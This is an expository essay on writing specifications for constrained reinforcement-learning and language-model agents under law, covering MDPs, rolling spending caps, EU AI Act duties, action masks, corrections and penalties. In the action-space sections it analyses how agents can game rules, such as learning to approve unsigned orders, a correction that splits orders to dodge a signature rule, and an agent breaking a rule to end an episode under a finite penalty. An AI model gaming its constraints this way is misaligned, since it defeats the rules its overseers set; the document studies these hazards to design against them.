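# Specification Formats for Constrained Reinforcement-Learning Agents in Regulated Settings

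## What has to be specified, and what comes from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and learns from experience to make the total reward as large as possible. Constrained reinforcement learning adds limits on the agent's behaviour that are separate from the reward. A specification is a written statement of what the agent observes, what it may do, what it maximises and which limits it must obey. Its writers fix it before training or deployment. In regulated settings, such as securities trading, driving, medicine or company payments, many of the limits come from law, so someone has to turn legal rules into a form that a machine can check.

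Suppose a company uses a program to handle purchase orders from its departments. For each order, the program can approve it, reject it, ask for a missing document or pass it to a manager. Before the program may run, someone has to specify what it sees (the amount and the supplier, and perhaps the department's remaining budget), which of the four actions it may take on its own, what counts as doing the job well, and which rules it must always follow, for example that no order above €10,000 goes out without a second signature. A company's procurement manual usually covers part of this, and staff fill the gaps by using common sense and asking colleagues who know. Where the program's specification has a gap, the program either has no guidance or learns whatever behavior happened to earn reward in training.

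### The Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning has a standard form for most of that list, the Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a tuple $(S, A, P, r, \gamma)$.

$S$ is the set of states. In the purchasing problem, a state might consist of the order's amount, its supplier and category, and the money left in the department's budget. $A$ is the set of actions, here the four operations. $P(s'|s,a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Approving a €4,000 order lowers the budget by €4,000 with near certainty, but somebody must estimate the chances of a late delivery or a duplicate invoice, or the agent must learn them from experience. The reward $r(s,a)$ is a single number for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The discount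 factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$ in the sum.

"Markov" means that, under $P$, the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include anything from the past that still matters.

A policy $\pi(a|s)$ is the rule by which the agent picks actions; it gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a policy is the discounted sum of rewards that it can expect to collect,

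$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots\right],$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything that may happen while the agent follows $\pi$. Learning means searching for a policy that makes $J$ as large as possible.

In this formula, changing $P$ or $\gamma$ can change the best policy even when the states, actions and rewards stay the same. Suppose that approving an order gives a reward of 1, rejecting it gives 0, and one approved order in ten leads to a dispute thirty steps later, with a reward of −20. With $\gamma = 0.99$, approving has an expected return of $1 - 0.1 \times 20 \times 0.99^{30}$, or about −0.48, so the best policy is to reject. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the dispute is discounted so heavily that it hardly matters, and the return rises to about 0.92, so the best policy is to approve. Approving is also best if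 $\gamma$ stays at 0.99 but the dispute rate falls to one in twenty, which gives a return of about 0.26.

The purchasing program will lack some relevant information, such as whether two suppliers have the same owner or whether the goods on a delivery note really arrived. The partially observable MDP accounts for this by adding a set of observations and the probability of each, given the action just taken and the state it led to. The policy's input is then the whole history of observations and actions, which makes the problem much harder to solve. Ashton (2021), in *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques*, argued that agents under law need this larger input even where nothing is hidden. For example, a department that wants €18,000 of furniture can send two orders of €9,000, neither of which needs a second signature. Only a policy with access to the earlier order can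 treat the later one as a breach. The alternative is to add a state variable that records whether a forbidden sequence has occurred, but Ashton noted that the state space grows with each rule that needs one.

### What regulation adds

Ashton was early in pointing out that research on safe reinforcement learning had dealt mostly with physical safety, and called the existing work on regulated environments "thin". A speed limit is easy to specify because it rules out certain states and can be written as a simple inequality. Other laws are harder to specify because they depend on causation or intent. The UK's financial regulator prohibits trading algorithms from creating or contributing to disorderly markets, so the same market conditions may put one trader in breach but not another, depending on who caused them. Spoofing, the placing of orders with the intent to cancel them, depends on the trader's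 purpose. The focus on physical safety persists. Kushwaha and colleagues illustrate limits that must hold at every step with torque limits for robots, safe distances between cars and altitude corridors for drones, although the last of these is partly a matter of airspace law.

Legal duties also originate outside the task. An agent buying office furniture may need a second signature because a statute, a contract or an auditor requires one, and the rule changes when that requirement changes. Writing the rule as a separate item, with its source beside it, lets someone find and amend it without reconsidering what the agent should maximise.

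Some actions cannot be undone. Making the next thousand payments correctly does not recover a payment to a fraudster's account, so a limit on the average number of bad payments poorly expresses a rule against making any. Irreversible actions also make learning difficult, because reinforcement learning relies on trial and error. Ashton considered the usual solutions. Training in a simulator limits the harm from mistakes, but the simulator may misrepresent the real environment. Training in the real environment under a human overseer works only where the person can keep up, which rules out fast trading. Purchasing is slow enough for an overseer, but oversight takes up some of the time the program was meant to save. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed specification format for agents built on language models, ties human oversight to a "reversibility window", the period in which someone can still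 undo an action. That window may last until the supplier ships for a purchase order but only minutes for a bank transfer, so a manager who reviews the transfer the next morning may be too late to undo it.

Finally, a regulated company must give outsiders evidence of compliance. An inspector who arrives in March wants to know which rules applied to an order approved in November, whether anything checked them, and what the result was. A good learned policy does not provide this evidence. Its weights may encode a strong tendency to follow the rules, but no one can tell from them whether a check took place. Besanson complains that companies currently produce compliance evidence as documentation added to a system whose designers never planned for it.

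### Specifying, training and enforcing

When people say that an agent "has" a constraint, they can mean any of three different things, as the signature rule illustrates.

Specifying the rule means stating it in terms a machine can test. This requires deciding whether the €10,000 includes tax, whether two orders to the same supplier in one week count together, and whose signature is sufficient. The result is a predicate, a test on states and actions that returns true or false.

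Training an agent to follow the rule means shaping its policy. The developers might run it in a simulated purchasing department and subtract reward for each breach, or they might use a constrained MDP, which counts breaches separately from the reward and keeps their expected total below a limit. If training goes well, the policy seldom breaks the rule in conditions like the simulator's.

A component between the agent and the payment system enforces the rule while the agent runs. It evaluates the predicate on each proposed order and refuses those that fail. It works the same way whether the policy came from reinforcement learning, a language model or a human clerk.

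Success at one of these does not ensure success at the others. A well-trained policy without enforcement may perform very well in simulation and still approve an order that breaks the rule, if that kind of order never appeared in simulation. A gate around an untrained policy enforces the rule, but the agent may keep proposing orders that the gate blocks and so complete few purchases. If the predicate is wrong, for example because it leaves out tax, training and enforcement will both apply the wrong rule. Besanson concedes that when a predicate misses a class of harmful actions, auditors can check the system only "against the wrong specification".

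Ashton divided the work in a similar way, into encoding the law, determining whether behaviour is legal, and learning a policy under that restriction, and advised tackling the tasks in that order while acknowledging that they may be heavily intertwined in practice. The second task connects the other two. The same arbiter, a function that takes a stretch of behaviour and returns "legal" or "illegal", can supply the penalty during training, the veto at run time and the verdict when someone reviews the log afterwards. The difficulty is providing the input the arbiter needs, which varies by rule. It needs only the current state for a speed limit, but it needs the history to detect order splitting, and for an offence that depends on intent it may need the agent's policy and even its reward function.

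### Borrowing the vocabulary for language-model agents

Many of the agents that companies now want to use for purchasing were never trained for it. Each is a general language model that reads the order, plans steps and acts through tools, which are software functions such as "look up supplier" or "release payment". Besanson applies the vocabulary of reinforcement learning to these agents and specifies each one by a tuple of state, action space, reward and constraints.

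A fair amount carries over from reinforcement learning. The state is still what the agent can observe and use, with partial observability as the default. The action space is still a declared set, now of registered tools. Someone still has to state what the agent should maximise. Besanson requires either a weighted sum with explicit weights or a strict order of priorities with a rule for ties, plus a time horizon and a statement of how much worse one kind of error is than the other. For the purchasing program, this last item means the company must decide how many good orders it will hold up to stop one bad one, a number most companies have probably never set.

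The four-part tuple leaves out the transition probabilities and the discount factor. In the earlier example, the same states, actions and rewards made approval right or wrong depending on the dispute rate and $\gamma$. The tuple alone is therefore not enough to compute a return, the chance that a department overspends before the year ends, or how often the signature rule will send an order to a manager. The time horizon does a little of what $\gamma$ did, since it fixes how far ahead results count, but it gives no information about which results are likely.

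How much this matters depends on the rule. A gate can check from the order alone whether it exceeds €10,000 and lacks a second signature. Enforcing a rule against commitments that will foreseeably exhaust the budget requires a forecast, and Ashton thought that almost all laws require a model of the environment to determine whether an action is legal.

Much of reinforcement learning is "model-free" and never writes $P$ down either, but a model-free learner has an environment or a simulator that produces transitions, and from enough of those its developers can estimate a return. The borrowed tuple comes with no such source, though a company could build a test environment to provide one. Besanson presents the format as a step before optimisation and holds that a specification can be compiled into a constrained MDP "where appropriate", but whoever compiles it has to supply the missing parts.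 That will often be hard, for reasons Besanson gives: these agents assemble part of their state as they run, through retrieval and tool calls, new tools can extend the action space, and the people who set the objective keep renegotiating it.

In reinforcement learning, the reward shapes the policy, so changing the reward and retraining changes the behaviour. Besanson uses the word more broadly, to include a declared business objective, a scoring rule or a ranking criterion. A scoring rule steers the agent's choices if the program uses it to choose between candidate actions. But a sentence in a policy document about minimising cost while keeping deliveries on time does not train the language model, whose habits come from its developer's training on other signals and for other purposes. In that case, the "reward" entry is good evidence of what the company wanted but weak evidence of what the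 agent will do, and theorems about optimal policies do not apply to it. Rules in the agent's prompt call for the same caution. They only influence what it proposes, much as training would, so Besanson treats them as a way to save effort and does not count them as enforcement.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

The European Union's AI Act shows what a regulator may want. The relevant articles bind only systems in the legal class "high-risk". The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists examples including recruitment software, exam scoring, credit scoring that can deny someone a loan, and safety components in transport and in robot-assisted surgery. Agents that drive or help to treat patients are closer to this class than a program that buys a company's furniture, which may well fall outside it.

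The European Commission's text of *Article 11* requires technical documentation to be ready before the system reaches the market, kept up to date, and sufficient for authorities to assess compliance. The European Commission's text of *Annex IV* lists the required contents, including "what the system is designed to optimise for", which comes close to a legal requirement to declare the reward. The annex has no separate heading for an action space or a list of constraints. A provider, the party that develops the system and puts it on the market, would have to include them under the system's "general logic" or the measures for human oversight.

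The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limits, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it in a safe state. If an agent releases payments, a transfer may be impossible to reverse, so the specification has to let a person step in before the money is sent. It also has to define a safe halt for when, for example, forty orders are half processed.

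The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, with accuracy levels and metrics declared in the instructions for use. It also requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. A purchasing agent that learns from its own approvals could easily create such feedback, because the suppliers it once favoured build up a record and the others cannot. Article 72, reproduced as amended in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX*, requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime and to evaluate continuing compliance, under a written monitoring plan.

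As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply in practice to high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the part of the Act that contains Articles 11, 14 and 15. These articles now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Article 72 is in a chapter that was not postponed, so on paper it has applied since the Act's general date of 2 August 2026. But it covers high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them were postponed, so in practice it should begin to bind on the same dates as the other articles. Systems already on the market by those dates come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly,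 except for systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. If a provider retrains an agent every few months, someone will have to decide whether a new reward or constraint is a significant design change.

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have since published one harmonised standard, on quality management. Conforming to a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of compliance with the requirements it covers. Providers choosing a specification format today have no such standard for documentation, oversight or robustness, so they must justify their choice on its merits.

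## The state: what the agent must, may and may not observe

In a regulated setting, the state has to pass a test on top of the Markov property: every constraint in the specification must be decidable from it. Take two histories that lead to the same state, and suppose the agent proposes the same action after each. If the rule permits the action in one case and forbids it in the other, the state is missing something. In symbols, let $\sigma(h)$ be the state recorded after history $h$, and let $\varphi(h,a)$ be true when the rule permits action $a$ after $h$. The rule is decidable from the state if

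$$\sigma(h)=\sigma(h') \;\Rightarrow\; \varphi(h,a)=\varphi(h',a)\quad\text{for every action } a.$$

Besanson adds that the check must return its answer within the time available at the point where it runs. A ten-second database query is no use if the order is sent after one second.

### A rolling spending cap

Suppose the purchasing program may spend at most €500,000 in any 24 hours, and the state contains only the current order, for €80,000. The order is within the cap if the program has spent €100,000 in the past 24 hours, but breaks it if the program has spent €450,000. The state is the same in both cases, so no check based on the state alone can distinguish them.

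Now add $W$, the total spent in the past 24 hours. The check becomes $W + a \le 500{,}000$, where $a$ is the amount of the order. One extra number is enough to decide the order, but it isn't enough to keep itself up to date. The update is

$$W_{t+1} = W_t + a_t - e_{t+1},$$

where $a_t$ is the amount just spent (zero if the order did not go ahead) and $e_{t+1}$ is the sum of the orders that have turned 24 hours old since the last update. To find $e_{t+1}$, the system needs the time and amount of every order still in the window. Say the program spent €200,000 at 10:00 on Monday and €250,000 at 15:00. At 09:59 on Tuesday $W$ is €450,000, and an €80,000 order fails because it would bring the total to €530,000. At 10:01 the first order has dropped out, $W$ is €250,000, and the same order passes.

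Someone also has to decide whether an order exactly 24 hours old still counts, and whether the clock starts at approval or at payment. A total that resets at midnight needs no list of past orders, but it is a different rule because the program could spend €500,000 at 23:59 and another €500,000 at 00:01. Hourly subtotals are a better shortcut and require storing only 25 numbers. If each subtotal counts until its whole hour has left the 24-hour window, any errors will make the limit stricter.

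Besanson's sample specification for a procurement agent includes a cap of this kind. It slows the agent down once the rolling total reaches €475,000, and runs the check after the order has gone through. The formula adds the order's amount to the rolling total, but the sample does not specify whether that total already includes the order. If it does, the formula counts the order twice, so an €80,000 order on top of €380,000 gives €540,000 instead of €460,000.

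The sample counts spending per principal, the person or body the agent acts for. Two programs that buy for the same principal but keep separate totals could each stay under the cap while spending €900,000 between them. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026), a conceptual framework without experiments, handles such cases with a shared state for facts that no single agent's history contains. Delegation creates a related problem, because a sub-agent that is given only what it needs to call the ordering tool can't evaluate the cap. Besanson therefore moves the check up the chain to the first agent that has the necessary state.

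Many rules about the past need much less than a list of orders. Reading a confidential database and sending an external email may each be harmless, but an email sent after the reading may leak data. Ordinary access control checks only who is acting and the type of action, so it misses the combination. Kaptein and colleagues keep a small set of values for each task, such as the highest sensitivity of any data read so far and whether a person has given approval, and update it at every step. They call this set a "sufficient statistic" because it contains everything from the past that the rules need. However, it is sufficient only for the rules its designers had in mind. If a new rule depends on a value nobody tracked, the company has to reconstruct it from old logs or start counting from zero.

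### Budgets that the policy can see

A gate needs the running total of cost to apply the rule, and the policy benefits from seeing it too. *SCPO* (2023) illustrates this with a ten-step task in which the total cost may not exceed 5. The agent reaches the limit at step 5 and must then switch to the safe action. If its state doesn't include the cost so far, it has to guess when to switch.

Researchers often store what is left of the budget instead of what the agent has spent. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) gives the update as

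$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - l_t}{\gamma_l}, \qquad z_0 = d,$$

where $d$ is the full budget, $l_t$ is the safety cost of the step and $\gamma_l$ is a discount factor for later costs. With $\gamma_l = 1$, this is plain subtraction. The next value depends only on the present one and on the current step, so, as *Saute RL* (2022) points out, $z$ can join the state without breaking the Markov property. The starting budget is then just an initial value, which lets one trained policy work with several budgets. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the cumulative cost in place of the whole cost history for limits that must hold at every step.

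More recent work builds on the same idea. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) computes in advance which actions would leave too little budget to finish safely, and removes them before the agent chooses. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) deals with tasks that have no final step, such as purchasing.

The subtraction formula doesn't work for a rolling cap, because the budget refills as old orders expire. On Tuesday at 09:59, the purchasing program has €50,000 left. A policy that observes only this number might reject the €80,000 order or split it, even though waiting two minutes would be best. To learn to wait, the policy would also need to observe when the next large amount expires.

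### Learning what to remember

People can sometimes judge whether a whole run is acceptable without being able to write a formula for the rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, Low and Kumar (2024) trained a model on runs labelled acceptable or unacceptable. For each simulated control task, they collected about 400,000 runs from an unconstrained agent, and a script labelled them using a rule hidden from the model. One rule capped average speed over the last 50 steps, and another allowed the agent outside a safety zone for at most 15% of the last 20 steps. The model, a recurrent neural network, processes a run step by step and compresses it into a summary vector. It classified 97–99% of runs correctly.

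Low and Kumar then compared a policy that could see the summary with one that could not. The policy with the summary did better on three tasks, which involved two walking robots and a car driving in circles. The policy without it still did decently on almost all the tasks, possibly because the current state often contains some information about the past.

The follow-up, *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025), estimates which steps caused a breach. If a reviewer accepts the first 20 steps of a run but rejects the first 40, the breach happened between steps 21 and 40. The model gives each step a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors is the predicted probability that the run is still acceptable. A sharp drop in that probability marks a suspicious step. On 12 simulated tasks, the method learned policies that met the constraint without being given the cost function or the limit.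 It assumes that a breach can never be undone, which rules out cases such as a missing signature that the company may lawfully obtain the next day.

I would be wrong to treat these models as substitutes for a written state variable where one is possible.

Addition can track spending against a €500,000 cap exactly, which a classifier with 97% accuracy can't do. A learned memory suits matters of judgement. Low and colleagues give the example of a car leaving its lane to avoid a pothole, which may be fine at low speed but unacceptable in bad weather. Even there, they describe the learned factors as surrogates rather than the recovered rule, so an auditor can't read the rule from them.

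Sometimes the specification needs to add only a small memory to the state. In *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025), an agent had to pass through a certain corner on the way to its goal. The baseline reward-based methods could not express this rule step by step, so they received a penalty spread over every step of a run that broke it. A single bit recording whether the agent had visited the corner would have made the rule checkable when the agent reached the goal. An automaton supplies this kind of memory.

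### Sources, memory and age

Besanson requires four declarations about the state: the kinds of input, the sources the agent retrieves them from, the kind of memory, and the age beyond which data is stale. The procurement sample lists purchase orders, supplier records and the state of the budget as inputs. Purchase-order data may be at most 60 seconds old and supplier records at most 24 hours old. The default limit for all other data is five minutes.

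The sample lists no source for the budget. The system may compute it from the purchase orders, or the five-minute default may apply. If the program places a €30,000 order every 20 seconds, a total that is 60 seconds old can miss three orders (€90,000), and one that is five minutes old can miss fifteen (€450,000, nearly the whole cap). A safer design reserves the amount in the ledger in the same operation that approves the order. If the sample's "episodic" memory lasts only for one task, the ledger must also be stored outside the agent.

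Stale supplier records are a harder problem. The sample has a hard constraint that the supplier must be verified and must not match a sanctions list, with zero tolerance for missed violations. Yet if authorities sanction a supplier just after the system fetches its record, the program can keep ordering from it for almost 24 hours, and the log will show that every check passed. The zero tolerance applies to the predicate's accuracy on the data it receives, so the age limit on that data needs as much scrutiny as the predicate. It also matters when the age is counted from, because a record fetched ten seconds ago from a register updated weekly may be a week out of date. The specification also needs a response to stale data, such as fetching it again, refusing the order or asking a person.

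### Inputs that law bars

The EU's consumer credit directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026 according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023), requires some inputs and forbids others. A lender must assess whether the borrower can repay, using relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other finances. Under Article 18(3), as reproduced on Lawplayer, that information may not include the special categories of data in the EU's data protection regulation, such as data on health, religion, ethnic origin and trade union membership. Lenders also may not use social networks as an external source. Article 19(5), also on Lawplayer, extends the ban on special categories to data found in credit databases.

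Specification writers should work from the legal text rather than the European Parliament's summary. The summary states that the information "does not have to include" the special categories, which a developer could easily read as permission to include them.

For employment systems, Besanson suggests a hard constraint that blocks protected characteristics from the inputs. This is easy to check for a named column, but other inputs can still reveal the same information. For example, a German payslip, which is ordinary evidence of income, can show church tax, and a bank statement can show union dues.

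Less obvious columns can do the same. Suppose two postcodes have 500 applicants each. The first has 400 from group A and 100 from group B, and the second has the reverse. A model that never sees the group but approves everyone in the first postcode and nobody in the second approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B. A model may well learn a similar rule if repayment in the training data differed between the postcodes for any reason. Weak clues such as shop names, first names and working hours can reveal more together than any one of them does alone.

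A developer can test whether the remaining inputs reveal a barred characteristic by trying to predict it from them. But the test needs the true characteristic for at least a sample of people, and the lender may have no right to process it. The decidability test has the same problem, because nobody can check whether a policy obeys a rule against unequal approval rates if the state excludes group membership. One solution is to separate what the policy observes from what an auditor observes, and to let the auditor hold the sensitive data under its own legal basis.

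### The operating domain

Some limits rule out whole states, unlike a constraint, which rules out actions in a given state. In driving, the operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the manufacturer intends an automated system to drive safely. Outside those conditions, the agent should not act at all.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of draft United Nations rules, lists what a manufacturer must describe: geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting, and other road users and traffic. The UN's forum for vehicle regulation adopted its first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). For the purchasing program, a comparable domain might be limited to certain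 product categories, euro payments, and the hours when a manager is on duty.

The domain has to pass the decidability test like any other rule. A car that may not drive in heavy rain must be able to measure rain early enough to stop safely.

Aviation has borrowed the concept, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes how hard it is to define there. The European aviation regulator defines the domain by operating conditions such as environment, geography and time of day. Some engineers monitor those conditions, while others define the domain by the ranges and distributions of the model's input data. The results can differ, because a camera image of a runway may meet every listed condition and still look unlike anything in the training data. A specification should therefore state which kind of domain it means, or include both.

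### Conditions that someone has to estimate

Rules often depend on a condition that no sensor measures directly. *Internalizing Investment Mandates* (Yıldız, Chatterji et al., 2026) studies a portfolio agent whose limits change with the market regime. The agent must hold at least 40% in equities in a bull market and at most 30% in a crisis. A statistical model estimates the regime from market data, and its label determines which limits are checked. If the model labels a real crisis as a bull market, a portfolio with 50% in equities passes the check even though it breaks the crisis limit.

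The policy in this study receives only the label, not the model's probabilities, so a regime that is 51% likely looks the same as one that is 99% likely. In one configuration, the agent broke the crisis limits on 25.6% of the first three days after a regime change and on 12.4% of later days. For bull markets, the figures were 22.3% and 7.5%. Yıldız and colleagues attribute part of this to the detector's delay, but they score compliance against the detector's own label, so a late label can't by itself produce a recorded breach. The extra breaches more likely come from a policy that reacts slowly once the label has changed, and days with a wrong label may not be counted as breaches at all.

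Showing the policy the probabilities would help only partly, because no portfolio can hold at least 40% and at most 30% in equities at once. The mandate could instead make the label itself the legal condition, for example by tying the limits to a published index. The label would then be correct by definition, but the limits might suit the market poorly.

That solution doesn't work in medicine, because the label doesn't change how well a patient's kidneys function. Suppose a drug's full dose is forbidden when a measure of kidney function is below 30, and a patient's estimate is 33 with a standard error of 5. If errors are normally distributed, there is a 27% chance that the true value is below 30. A program that receives only the label "adequate" can't distinguish this patient from one with an estimate of 90. If the state includes the estimate and its standard error, the specification can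 set a maximum acceptable probability that the true value is below 30. Suppose that wrongly giving the full dose is 50 times as bad as wrongly withholding it, the ratio that Besanson's sample uses for purchase orders. The program should then withhold the full dose when that probability exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%.

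## The action space: typed operations, masks and corrections

The simplest way to impose a rule on an agent is to leave the forbidden act out of its action space. If the purchasing program has no operation for changing a supplier's bank details, it needs no training against changing them, and nobody can use a forged email to trick it into changing them. This works only if the remaining operations are narrow. A program that can run any query on the supplier database can still use one to change the details.

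Leaving an operation out of the action space works for rules without exceptions. Most rules permit an act in some circumstances, so the specification has to restrict the operation instead of removing it.

### Types, bounds and plan length

For software agents, the usual first step is a typed signature, which lists the arguments of an operation and the values each may take. The second-signature rule could become two operations:

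```
approve(order: open order of at most €10,000)
approve_signed(order: open order, second_signatory: employee with signing rights)
```

An order for €14,000 fits only the second form, and the software rejects the call if the signatory is missing. The types do not prevent two orders of €9,000, because each is a valid argument on its own.

Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, specified the actions in a strategy game in a similar way. Each action consists of eight numbers with fixed ranges, including the acting unit's position, the action type (one of six) and a direction. On a 24 × 24 map, these ranges allow about 3.6 billion combinations. Usually only two units can act, so a position picked at random has a 2 in 576 (0.35%) chance of being valid. Types exclude malformed actions, but most well-formed actions may still be impossible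 at a given moment.

In physical or medical control, actions are often quantities, and a numeric bound serves as the type. The usual limits for an adult taking paracetamol by mouth are 0.5 to 1 g per dose, at least four hours between doses, and at most 4 g in 24 hours. Designers can build the first limit into the action "give dose" as a fixed range, but the other two depend on what the patient has already taken. A dose of 1 g every four hours respects the first two limits but adds up to 6 g a day, so the program also needs a rolling total like the one for the spending cap.

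A specification can also cap the number of steps in a plan. Kang Liu's *Optimizing Conversational Product Recommendation via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a conceptual proposal without experiments, gives a sales agent a predefined set of utterances and a maximum number of dialogue turns. The agent observes how many turns remain, so it can make its important moves early. An agent that moves money should start a payment only if enough calls remain to finish it, for example three if it must reserve the money, release it and record it.

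### From a rule to a mask

Rules of this kind define an allowed set for each state,

$$A(s)=\{a\in A : \varphi(s,a)\ \text{is true}\},$$

where $\varphi$ is the rule's predicate. For the signature rule, someone can write the set down directly. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this a "specified" set and contrasts it with a "derived" one, which follows from limits on the states the system may reach. A rule against running out of money before December gives a derived set, because today's order is allowed only if it leaves a way to get through the year. Shields, which look ahead with a model, compute sets of this second kind.

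An action mask applies $A(s)$ to the policy's choice. Suppose an order for €14,000 arrives without a second signature, and the program can approve, reject or escalate it. The policy network gives each action a score $z_a$, and the software takes the exponential of each score. Say the results are 6, 3 and 1. Without a mask, the software divides each by the total of 10, and the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The mask multiplies the value for "approve" by 0 and the others by 1, which leaves 0, 3 and 1. The total is now 4, so the probabilities become 0, 0.75 and 0.25. In general,

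$$\pi_m(a|s)=\frac{m(s,a)\,e^{z_a}}{\sum_b m(s,b)\,e^{z_b}},$$

where $m(s,a)$ is 1 if $a$ is in $A(s)$ and 0 otherwise.

Rejecting is still three times as likely as escalating. Rejection may be the wrong response, since the policy's strong preference for approval suggests that the order is good and only lacks a signature. The mask only removes the unlawful choice, so a company that wants such orders escalated has to either specify that as well or train the policy with the mask in place.

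The mask also changes what the policy learns. Policy-gradient methods adjust the scores after each action. If the program rejects the order and receives a reward of 1, the adjustments without a mask are proportional to −0.6 for approving, +0.7 for rejecting and −0.1 for escalating. When the mask forbids approving, they are 0, +0.25 and −0.25. Huang and Ontañón proved that this is a correct gradient for the masked policy.

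### Mask, correct or penalise

Alternatively, the policy can choose any action. If the choice is forbidden, the system can replace it with the nearest allowed action, or penalise it and end the episode.

Huang and Ontañón found that masking invalid actions worked better than penalizing them. They trained agents to harvest resources on maps of four sizes, where the maximum score was 40. Masked agents scored 40 on every map. Agents penalized for each invalid action reached 40 only on the smallest map, with a penalty of 0.01, and scored at most 1 on the three larger ones. With a penalty of 1, agents on the smallest map avoided invalid actions entirely but collected nothing.

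*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the difference. In the survival game Craftax, an agent can descend only when it stands on a staircase. Attempts elsewhere do nothing, so training lowers the action's score there. Because the network shares parameters between states, the score also falls at staircases the agent has not yet reached. For $n$ actions, the probability of the action at its first valid occurrence is at most $e^{-K}/n$, where $K$ is the sum of these reductions. With 43 actions, a $K$ of 5.5 lowers this bound from 2.3% to below 0.01%. In the experiment, the probability fell that far within 50 million frames.

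This result needs adapting before it applies to law. The theorem assumes that invalid actions are worse than some valid alternative. That is true of descending where there are no stairs, but approving an order without a signature works and may earn a reward. Unmasked training would teach the program to do it. A penalty heavy enough to prevent that could spread in the same way and make the program reluctant to approve signed orders.

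A policy trained with a mask comes to depend on it. Zabounidis and colleagues' masked agent scored 45.6 on Craftax with the mask and −0.9 without it. When they added a part of the network trained to predict which actions are valid, the agent scored 43.2 without the true mask. The predictions were 99% accurate. That is good enough for a game but not for a hard constraint, so a regulated agent should stop if the service that computes the mask goes down.

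Nearest-action correction suits quantities. It solves

$$\tilde a=\arg\min_{\hat a\in A(s)}\ \mathrm{dist}(a,\hat a).$$

If a patient has taken 3.4 g of paracetamol in the past 24 hours, the limit is 4 g, and the program proposes 1 g, the correction reduces the dose to 0.6 g, the nearest allowed amount. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) points out that discrete actions may have no usable measure of distance between them. Even where there is one, the nearest allowed action may defeat the rule's purpose. If orders above €10,000 need a signature and the program proposes approving €14,000 without one, the correction approves €10,000. That leaves €4,000 for a second order, so the correction splits the order and avoids the signature requirement.

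It also weakens learning. Proposals of 0.7 g, 1 g and 5 g all become 0.6 g and earn the same reward, so the policy gets no signal that 5 g was the worst. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this "action aliasing". The corrected actions also cluster at the edge of the allowed set, where an error in the model matters most. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this clustering in simulated driving by choosing the allowed action with the lowest estimated risk instead. In Krasowski and colleagues' experiments on balancing a pendulum and a quadrotor, masking, projection and replacement with another safe action all kept the system safe. Replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms, and training improved further when each intervention also reduced the agent's reward.

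Penalising a disallowed action and ending the episode is common for language models, because their output is text and the list of allowed actions can go into the prompt. *VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for chess. A program parses the model's answer, and a move that is not on the list, or an answer the program can't parse, incurs a fixed penalty and ends the attempt. In the limit of an infinite penalty, the best policy never leaves the list, as with a hard mask. With a finite penalty, an agent can sometimes do better by breaking a rule to end the episode. For example, if it expects to lose 8 points over the rest of the episode and the penalty is 5, it does best by breaking the rule at once.

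Masking, correction and penalties leave different evidence of the same €14,000 order. With a mask, the log shows an ordinary rejection, and an auditor can't tell that the unmasked policy would have approved the order 60% of the time. The software has already computed that probability, so it is easy to store with $A(s)$. A corrected action needs two log entries, one for the proposal and one for what the system executed. Without the first, a program that repeatedly proposes 5 g of paracetamol appears to prescribe safely. A penalised attempt is the easiest to see, provided that the log keeps failed episodes.

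### Masks that are expensive to compute

All of this assumes the software can compute $A(s)$ before the agent acts. In civil engineering, an action may be a design change, and checking it against the project's constraints can take extensive simulation. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) studies an agent that has to discover the mask by trying actions. An invalid attempt ends the episode, so the agent loses the remaining reward.

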